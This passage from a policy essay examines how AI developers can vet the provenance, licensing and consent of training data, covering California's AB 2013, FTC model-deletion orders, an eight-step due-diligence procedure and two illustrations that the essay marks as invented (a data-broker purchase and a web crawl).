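
- the sources or owners of the datasets
- the number of data points, which may be a range
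- whether the data includes anything under copyright, trademark or patent
- whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
- whether they contain personal information
- when the developer collected the data, and when it first used the datasets
- whether it used synthetic data

Two of the twelve items go beyond the European template and would help rights holders. "Sources or owners" could be read to include the broker's name, and a developer that discloses copyrighted material in its training data admits a fact that a plaintiff might otherwise have to prove. However, the words "high-level summary" let a company answer all twelve in a page. The statute sets no penalty of its own, so anybody enforcing it would probably have to use California's general law against unfair business practices.

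Elon Musk's company xAI sued in late December 2025, arguing that the law takes its trade secrets, compels it to speak and is too vague to follow. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

In the minerals ruling, an obvious precedent for the complaint about compelled speech, the appeals court objected only to making companies describe their own goods in terms that implied moral guilt. It left the duty to investigate and report in place. California's AB 2013 requires dates, quantities and yes-or-no facts, and has no phrase comparable to "not found to be conflict free", so by the court's reasoning it should be easier to defend. The trade secret argument is more serious, because a developer's choice of data may be valuable to its competitors. Still, a company that discloses only broad categories of data reveals very little.

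### What three descriptions would tell a reader

The descriptions developers already publish vary greatly in usefulness. OpenAI's model documentation has long sorted training data into three broad groups: information publicly available on the internet, information it gets through partners, and information that users, trainers and researchers provide or generate. Anthropic's European summary is more detailed, with headings and size bands. Hugging Face named the public datasets used to train its small, openly developed model SmolLM3, so anybody can download them and search for a web address.

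| What the reader wants to know | OpenAI's usual description | Anthropic's European summary | Hugging Face on SmolLM3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did they take my website? | No answer | Only for the sites the template makes it list | Yes, by searching the web datasets |
| On what date? | No answer | No date for each page | Usually, from the datasets' own records |
| Who sold them private data? | Some partners are known from press releases | Licences and other private datasets separate, sellers unnamed | The named datasets are public |
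| Did the website have the right to publish the text? | No answer | No answer | No answer |

Disclosure is easier for Hugging Face because it uses open datasets. It has no broker to protect, and its competitors can already use the same files. A company that paid millions for an exclusive archive has good reason to keep the terms secret, but that hardly justifies hiding the broker's name from a customer who asks in confidence.

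A much stricter law wouldn't change the last row, because a developer can only publish what it knows, and it seldom knows the answer to the question in that row. Most mineral companies are in the same position after a decade of filings. Disclosure reveals that a developer kept records, but it doesn't create records that nobody upstream made.

Disclosing training data can also expose a company to lawsuits. Meta's paper on its first LLaMA model, in February 2023, listed Books3 among the sources, and the authors who sued Meta that July relied on it in their complaint. Meta's paper on Llama 2, published the same month as the lawsuit, described the training data only as a new mix of publicly available sources. Whatever Meta's reasons for saying less, any other company's lawyers would have concluded that naming sources invites lawsuits. A compulsory template reduces this problem because careful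 and careless developers at least have to fill in the same boxes.

### Orders to delete the model

Section 1502 sets no consequence for a company that gives a bad answer, but American consumer protection law sometimes does, and the company can lose its model.

The FTC's 2021 case against Everalbum, maker of the photo storage app Ever, set the pattern. According to the agency, the company told users it would not apply face recognition to their pictures unless they turned the feature on, but most users had it on by default and could not turn it off. The company combined faces from users' photographs with public datasets to develop face recognition that it sold to other businesses. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the photographs of users who had closed their accounts, and the models and algorithms it had developed with users' pictures.

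In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to a similar order over Kurbo, a diet app that had collected data from children under 13 without proper parental consent. It paid $1.5 million and had to destroy any algorithms derived from the data. In December 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted an order to delete the face images it had collected to spot shoplifters, and the models built from them, after its system wrongly flagged customers. The order against the location broker Gravy Analytics extends the deletion requirement to data products.

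The companies accepted these consent orders without a trial, and the models were narrow ones that each company could do without or rebuild. None was a large language model. A regulator that wanted to delete a large language model because 0.01% of its training text was unlawful would have to argue that the remedy was proportionate, and the developer would point to the millions of users who depend on the model. Under copyright law, a court can also order the destruction of infringing copies, and the New York Times asked for the destruction of OpenAI's models in its 2023 complaint. That request depends on whether a model counts as a copy of its training data, which is far from settled.

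Even so, the orders make provenance records more valuable. If a developer can show that a tainted delivery went into one model and not into four others, it can argue for limiting the order to that model. Without such records, it has to ask the regulator to take its word. Because retraining a large model costs far more than the fines in these cases, the threat of deletion also gives companies a reason to check their data before training that public reports and modest fines do not.

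### Would publicity drive developers away from small sources?

Section 1502 hurt people it was meant to help because buyers found it cheaper to stop buying from the region than to check their sources. Data developers face a similar calculation. If clearing a source takes a lawyer two days, the cost is small next to the price of a licence for a publisher's 500 million words, but it probably exceeds the value of 100,000 words from a local history society. A cautious developer would drop the society, and perhaps every source with little paperwork. Text in minority languages would be affected most, because much of it is on small sites that nobody has documented.

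The Data Provenance Initiative's *Consent in Crisis* (2024) is the best-known evidence of shrinking access to training data. Longpre and colleagues examined the robots.txt files and terms of use of about 14,000 websites that supply common training datasets. Within a year, site owners closed about 5% of all the text in one of these datasets, C4, to AI crawlers, and about 28% of the text from its most actively maintained and important sources. The sites' terms of use restricted crawling of 45% of C4. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for roughly a fifth of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers.

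On the web, site owners are shutting out buyers who want to keep collecting, often because the owners want payment. In Congo, by contrast, the buyers left while the miners still wanted to sell. Most of the closures that Longpre and colleagues measured came before the European summary requirement or AB 2013 applied to anybody, so disclosure laws cannot have caused them.

Another kind of disclosure may have helped, though. In August 2023, OpenAI published the name of its crawler, GPTBot, with instructions for blocking it, and many sites promptly did. Site owners can't block a commercial scraper by name if it poses as an ordinary browser, so GPTBot lost access to sites that disguised scrapers could still reach. Similarly, the mineral tagging scheme that published its incidents drew most of the criticism. Common Crawl also identifies its crawler, and when a publisher blocks it along with those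 of the big developers, university researchers who rely on its archive lose material.

The laws as written are unlikely to make developers boycott small sources. The European template doesn't require developers to name most small websites, so including one more adds no paperwork, and California accepts general descriptions. A law that required a full list of every page, with evidence of permission for each, would give rights holders far more information, but it would also give developers a much stronger reason to drop whatever they could not document.

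The harm would also be smaller. A miner loses the week's wages when a smelter stops buying, but the owner of a small website loses nothing when a developer stops scraping it for free, and may be relieved. The harm would fall on speakers of languages that models handle badly, and on small vendors and freelance writers who hoped to sell their work and can't afford to meet a large company's compliance demands. For the vendors and writers, the comparison with Congo is fairly close.

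The timing of the Congo boycott suggests a way to limit that damage. The boycott began in April 2011, three years before the first report was due and before most mines could prove where their ore came from. A disclosure law for data could allow "source unknown" as a lawful answer for a few years, so that nobody has to abandon a supplier overnight. Developers might keep giving that answer, however, as most companies that did due diligence on minerals were still doing in the tenth year. The law could therefore also require each developer to publish the share of its training text for which it holds no source address. Readers could then see whether the developer was trying to reduce that share, for example from 14% one year to 9% the next.

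## A sequence of checks for AI developers, worked through on two purchases

Disclosure laws tell developers what to publish about their training data, but not how to check it before training. The second draft of the European code of practice on copyright would have had signatories make reasonable efforts to check third-party datasets for copyright problems before signing a contract, and get assurances from the sellers of private datasets. According to Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*, the third draft reduced this to asking about robots.txt. COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that the drafters dropped even that after criticism from "all categories of stakeholders". Developers therefore have to put together their own procedure.

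### Eight steps

| Step | Evidence wanted | Who does it | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Map the chain and rank the risk | Name of every supplier and subcontractor, with document counts | Buyer and an engineer | Coltan exporters that allegedly used traders to obscure the chain |
| 2. Ask questions and demand documents | Signed answers, upstream contracts, written policies | Lawyer, with an engineer on the calls | App Annie's false assurances |
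| 3. Fix the contract | Warranty that covers model training, duty to notify, payment only for accepted data | Lawyer | Ross's contractors, who copied Westlaw |
| 4. Review the collection log | Address, date, login state, barriers and opt-outs for each page | Engineer who knows crawlers | Scrapers that disguise themselves to pass bot tests |
| 5. Test the data | Scans and samples that the developer runs itself | Data engineers | Abuse images in LAION-5B |
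| 6. Decide | Written decision and reasons for each part | Someone outside the team that wants the data | Anthropic's download of books it knew were pirated |
| 7. Store a record for each document | Source, licence, hash, decision, models trained | Data platform team | Meta's reconstruction of its downloads from old server logs |
| 8. Recheck | New opt-outs, lawsuits, suppliers and rulings | Owner of the purchase | Mobilewalla, which never looked at consent notices again |

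The cheap steps come first so that the developer can reject a bad purchase early. A few emails are enough to map most supply chains, and if a broker won't name its suppliers, the developer can stop before paying anyone to scan files.

The contract comes before the tests because the developer needs permission to hold the files while it tests them. A short evaluation agreement can let the developer scan and sample the data without training on it, and pay only for what it accepts. Lowenstein Sandler's *Key Considerations for Alternative Data and AI Vendors to Investment Firms* advises vendors to offer a free trial of a few weeks or months, with the same warranties that paying customers get.

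During the evaluation, the developer should keep the files on separate storage that training jobs cannot read. Security agencies from countries including Australia, Japan and the United States added advice on quarantining and testing AI data to their joint guidance in March 2026, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026). The scan for known abuse images should run before anyone opens a file. The quarantine should be short, since Anthropic got into trouble over its pirated library partly because it kept the books. If a developer refuses a delivery, it should delete the files and keep their hashes, unless its lawyers need the originals as evidence.

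One person should own each purchase from the first map to the last recheck. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 practitioners at nine organisations that build AI or supply data for it. Teams owned particular sources, models or checks, but nobody owned the chain that connected them, so a defect could pass through several stages that each looked correct. But the owner shouldn't make the final decision, because anyone who has spent two months arranging a purchase will want it to go through.

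The decision can have more than two outcomes. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Japanese project that builds open language models sorts its data into five levels. At L1 the project may train public models on the data, show passages in search results and redistribute the files. L2 rules out redistribution, and L3 also rules out search results. LX allows only models for internal experiments, and LZ allows no use at all. A buyer also needs the option to hold data back while the vendor looks for missing evidence. That option needs a deadline, or the files will stay on hold until staff forget the reason.

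Developers can model their stored record on *The KL3M Data Project* (Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz, 2025), for which a non-profit institute collected more than 132 million documents, mostly from American government and court sources. The institute stored each document's original file, source, licence status, hash and identifier. A developer should add the collection date, any opt-out signals, its own decision about the document and the models it trained on it. It should also log exceptions, and *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) lists approvals and waivers for particular sources among the things to log.

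The place of training is also worth recording. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Getty Images' main claim over training in its British lawsuit largely fell away because the company couldn't show that the training had happened in the United Kingdom.

### Why the checks need different evidence

Suppose that 1,000 bad sources reach a developer, and that each of three checks misses 30% of them. If the misses have nothing to do with one another, 300 sources get past one check, 90 get past two and 27 get past all three, which is 2.7%:

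0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027

Now suppose the three checks are a questionnaire, a warranty and a call with the vendor's compliance officer. All of them rely on the vendor's word. A vendor that lies in one will probably repeat the lie in the others, so the same 300 sources may get through all three.

Most sets of checks fall somewhere in between. Suppose that the vendor has forged the records for 200 of the 1,000 sources, and that the forgeries fool all three checks. Each check also misses one in eight of the other 800 by chance, so it still misses 300 in total. The share that gets past all three is then:

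0.2 + 0.8 × (1/8)³ ≈ 0.202

That is about 202 sources, and adding more checks of the same kind can't bring the number below 200. A much weaker test would help more if it didn't use the vendor's records. If the developer ran just one of the three checks and then a test that missed half of all bad sources, for reasons unrelated to why the check missed them, 150 bad sources would be left.

To judge whether two checks are independent, a developer can ask whether one party could falsify both. A vendor writes both its questionnaire answers and its list of contributors, but it doesn't write a newspaper's reply to an email or control a public archive's copy of a robots.txt file. Developers can create the same problem internally. An engineer told Gopinath and colleagues about using a trained model to find mislabelled data, but the model had the same blind spots as the labels because it had learned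 from labels of the same kind.

Checks that draw on different sources can still miss the same work. An obscure self-published novel, for example, may not appear in any index of protected books, and its author may have no website on which to opt out.

More checks also produce more false alarms. If each of three independent checks wrongly flags 5% of good sources, together they flag about 14% (1 − 0.95³). Developers should therefore ask about a flagged source before refusing it.

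### Illustration: ten million documents from a broker

In this invented example, a broker offers a developer 10 million documents for $2 million, or 20 cents each, and describes them as fully licensed for AI training.

**The map.** The broker names two suppliers. A news aggregator provided 6 million articles, 150,000 from each of 40 newspapers, and a forum-data company provided 3.95 million posts it had scraped from 12 forums. The broker says its own staff wrote the other 50,000 documents, which are worked answers to science questions, but on a follow-up call a product manager mentions that a subcontractor wrote them. The developer ranks these answers as the greatest risk per document because it wants them for fine-tuning, where a few hundred bad examples can do real damage.

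**The news articles.** The broker's answers to the questionnaire raise no concerns, so the developer asks for the aggregator's contracts with the newspapers. The broker produces 36 of the 40. Of these, 31 allow model training and five allow only search and media monitoring. The developer then writes to the 31 newspapers. Twenty-eight confirm that their contract is still in force, two reply that theirs expired last year, and one doesn't answer. The 28 also report that 300,000 of their articles are by freelancers who never granted training rights.

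The developer accepts 3.9 million articles. It refuses the freelance pieces and everything from the seven newspapers whose contracts don't cover training or have expired, 1.35 million articles in total. It holds back 750,000 from the newspaper that didn't answer and the four whose contracts are missing.

**The forum posts.** The supplier's log records every page as "logged out, no barriers met" and lists no refused requests, which is odd for a crawl of nearly 4 million pages. An engineer opens 400 randomly chosen addresses without an account, and 88 show only a login screen. All 88 are on two forums, which supplied 900,000 of the posts. Archived copies show that both forums already required a login in the month of the crawl.

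The developer refuses those 900,000 posts. It also holds back the other 3.05 million, because the log was wrong wherever the engineer could check it and nothing else supports the remaining entries. It gives the supplier 30 days to produce its raw server records. Meanwhile, the developer considers crawling the other ten forums itself and stopping at any barrier, which might be quicker.

The subcontractor's invoices show 4,000 paid hours for the 50,000 worked answers, or just under five minutes each. The developer's own chemists needed about 20 minutes for similar questions. The invoices came through the broker, but they are credible because they count against the broker. A detector that seldom flags human writing also flags 280 answers in a random sample of 1,000. The developer refuses all 50,000 answers because it cannot reliably pick out the ones written by humans.

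| Part | Accept | Hold back | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 3,900,000 | 750,000 | 1,350,000 |
| Forum posts | 0 | 3,050,000 | 900,000 |
| Worked answers | 0 | 0 | 50,000 |
| Total | 3,900,000 | 3,800,000 | 2,300,000 |

The developer pays $780,000 for the articles it accepted. Content scans of the news articles found no pirated books, abuse material or poisoned text, but such scans cannot detect missing consent.

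The developer has a good argument for refusing the whole package, since the broker was wrong about who wrote the answers and passed on a false log. It keeps the 3.9 million articles only because the newspapers themselves confirmed the rights. If they hadn't replied, the developer would have had only the broker's word and should have declined the purchase. Next time, it can approach the 28 newspapers directly.

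### Illustration: an open web crawl

The figures in this example are also invented. A developer wants to pretrain a general model on 3 billion pages from a public web archive. It has no vendor to question and no contract with a warranty, so steps 2 and 3 involve only reading the archive's documentation and terms. The developer has to rely on its own tests, the archive's records and lists that other people maintain.

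It downloads the original archive, because a filtered copy on a dataset hub may have lost the addresses and dates. One employee spends ten minutes on each of the 1,000 sites that supply the most text, which takes about 170 hours. Software then applies the rules below to every page. Each row counts only pages that the earlier rules kept.

| Rule | Pages removed |
|---|---|
| No usable address or collection date | 90 million |
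| Site is on a piracy blocklist | 15 million |
| Site had opted out by the collection date, or has since | 600 million |
| Page matches an index of protected books | 12 million |
| Domain changed hands shortly before collection (held back) | 60 million |

This leaves 2,223 million pages. The rule on opt-outs is stricter than American law requires, but it spares the developer a later argument about which date counts. The rule on domains guards against data poisoning through expired domains.

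The NSA and its partner agencies warn that because Wikipedia publishes snapshots at known times, an attacker can make edits just before a snapshot so that it includes them before volunteers undo them. The agencies cite an estimate that an attacker could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. The developer therefore compares two Wikipedia snapshots taken a month apart and keeps only passages that appear in both.

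Wikipedia's licence is a separate problem. Bommarito and colleagues asked the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, what an AI developer must do to comply with it. The Foundation replied that a general notice to customers wouldn't be enough, and the researchers left Wikipedia out. A developer that expects to win on fair use might reasonably include Wikipedia, and should write down that reasoning.

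No rule in the table shows whether a website had the right to publish a page. Reviewers therefore examine a random sample of 1,000 of the remaining pages and find 40 that appear to be copies posted without permission. That suggests a rate of about 4%, plus or minus 1.2 percentage points, or roughly 60 million to 115 million pages.

The developer accepts the 2,223 million pages for general pretraining and records the estimate with its decision. It can't describe the resulting model as trained on licensed data. If it wants to rely on the European permission for text and data mining, its lawyers also have to consider the pirated pages, which that permission doesn't cover. Before the next training run, the software checks the opt-outs again.

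### How published guidance compares

The NSA and its partners recommend stricter controls on data after it arrives than most developers are likely to use. They advise signing a dataset on arrival and storing each later change as a new entry in a ledger that nobody can rewrite. They also advise verifying the database's certificate before a training run and, if the check fails, aborting the run and auditing the database. These measures would catch tampering by an employee or intruder but not a bad purchase, because a folder of pirated books can have a valid signature and a perfect change history. The agencies wrote about security and said very little about copyright or consent.

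They also suggest that buyers consider requiring vendors to certify formally that a dataset contains no known compromised material. The certification is one more statement from the vendor, and the word "known" protects a vendor that didn't look. For web crawls, they suggest trusting an item only if it appears on many websites, since an attacker would have to change them all. That makes sense as a defense against poisoning, but it could mislead a developer about rights, because popular pirated books are on many websites too. It would also remove a lot of text in small languages that exists on only one site.

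Lowenstein Sandler's advice to vendors covers the early steps well. The firm recommends that vendors have a completed questionnaire ready, with redacted copies of underlying agreements, and put technical staff on follow-up calls. For very large AI training sets, it suggests summaries of how the vendor collected the data. The firm wants to help vendors close sales, and urges them in one heading not to let due diligence "present a hurdle". Nearly all the evidence it describes comes from the vendor, so a developer that received all of it would still need to contact newspapers and test addresses itself.

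*Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (Atlantic Council, 2025) recommends "Know Your Supplier", which is sensible but doesn't go far enough up the supply chain if the buyer checks only the company that sends the invoice. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) leaves organisations with the hard part, which is deciding which of its measures to prioritise based on their own assessment of the risks. That is reasonable for guidance that has to suit a hospital as well as an AI company.

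### What developers say they do

IBM gives an unusually full account of its vetting. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave it 95 out of 100, while the 13 companies assessed averaged about 40. Training data was among the subjects companies were least open about.

IBM reports that it collected 10 petabytes of data for its Granite language models and trained on a small part of it. IBM's system tags each document with details including its licence status, and connects to the company's data governance reviews. Petros Zerfos, who leads the data engineering team, said that IBM tracks the exact documents it used and keeps a record of most of the data it discarded. That record is useful when a rejected file turns up again in another vendor's package.

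IBM's reviewers considered each dataset's intended use, licence and usage restrictions, and the company kept a blocklist of websites that spread pirated material, according to NAND Research's *IBM Releases Granite Foundation Models for Enterprise AI*. For a model that also reads images, IBM removed public datasets that had unclear licences or came from outside the United States, according to *Granite Vision* (2025). This rule is crude and excludes many lawful datasets.

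IBM says that it vetted "each piece of training data", but software must have done nearly all of the vetting, because IBM's researchers extracted text from hundreds of billions of web files. IBM's claim that it avoided copyrighted content can't be literally true of a large web dataset, because most pages are under copyright from the moment somebody writes them. IBM probably means that it avoided sources with known restrictions. The transparency index measures what a company discloses, so a score of 95 doesn't show that the checks work.

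The Japanese project's vetting went further in one respect, because Liu and colleagues checked how other people had built a dataset as well as its licence label. They rejected permissively licensed datasets whose makers had used a model with terms that restrict what others may do with its output, such as GPT, Claude or Llama. These included FineWeb-Edu, a popular selection of educational web pages, because its makers had used Llama to help choose the pages. Liu and colleagues repeated the selection with an openly licensed model. They could only check how a dataset was built where its makers had documented their methods, and they acknowledge that they relied on public information.

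### Can anyone do this at web scale?

One practitioner who works on language models told Gopinath and colleagues about "the impossibility of knowing what is legal data and what's illegal data", but also said that their organisation trains only on data that "has checked all these boxes". Both statements can be true if people check the sources and software checks the documents.

Bommarito and colleagues worked this way. They evaluated hundreds of sources and accepted 16, which supplied the 132 million documents. A source passed if it was never under copyright, had entered the public domain, or had a licence that allowed training without awkward conditions. People still make mistakes at this stage. The paper describes Britain's Open Government Licence as restrictive enough to complicate training, but the researchers accepted British legislation under version 3.0 of it. There may be a good explanation,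 but a second reviewer should have asked for it in writing.

The software is fast. Liu and colleagues ran a small classifier over 24.5 billion web documents in about a day and a half on 128 graphics processors, or more than 5 million documents per processor-hour. At that speed, one processor could scan the broker's 10 million documents in about two hours and the 3 billion crawled pages in about 560. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, the bigger job would cost about $1,700. The classifier judged how educational a page was, and other scans may need larger models, but even a scan that cost a hundred times as much would be cheap compared with training a large model.

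The objection is right about permission. Nobody can ask the owners of 3 billion pages for permission, and no classifier can determine whether a forum user had the right to paste in an article. A developer can only estimate how common unauthorized copies are and decide whether to accept the risk. A developer that can't accept it has to use licensed or public domain text and may end up, like KL3M, with a collection dominated by laws, court records and government documents.

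Cost is a more serious problem for small developers. Suppose the checks on the broker's package took 120 hours of staff time at $150 an hour. They would cost $18,000, or 0.9% of the $2 million price, and the developer would have paid $460,000 for the documents it refused. On a $20,000 dataset, the same checks would cost almost as much as the data.

The NSA and its partners tell organisations that lack the resources for due diligence not to use web crawls until some trust infrastructure exists. A small developer can instead start from a collection that is already vetted and documented, such as KL3M or the Common Pile, and spend its time checking a sample. If it builds on an existing model, it can trace that model's declared datasets, as in the all-MiniLM-L6-v2 example. Jewitt and colleagues advise treating any model that declares no training data as a risk.

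For a small purchase, half a day is enough to ask who the original source is, write to that source directly, and look up ten files from each supplier. These checks wouldn't find poisoned documents or forged consent forms, but they would probably have exposed Books3. Small companies face the same possible damages as large ones. At the usual American minimum of $750 per work, 1,000 pirated books would cost a start-up $750,000.
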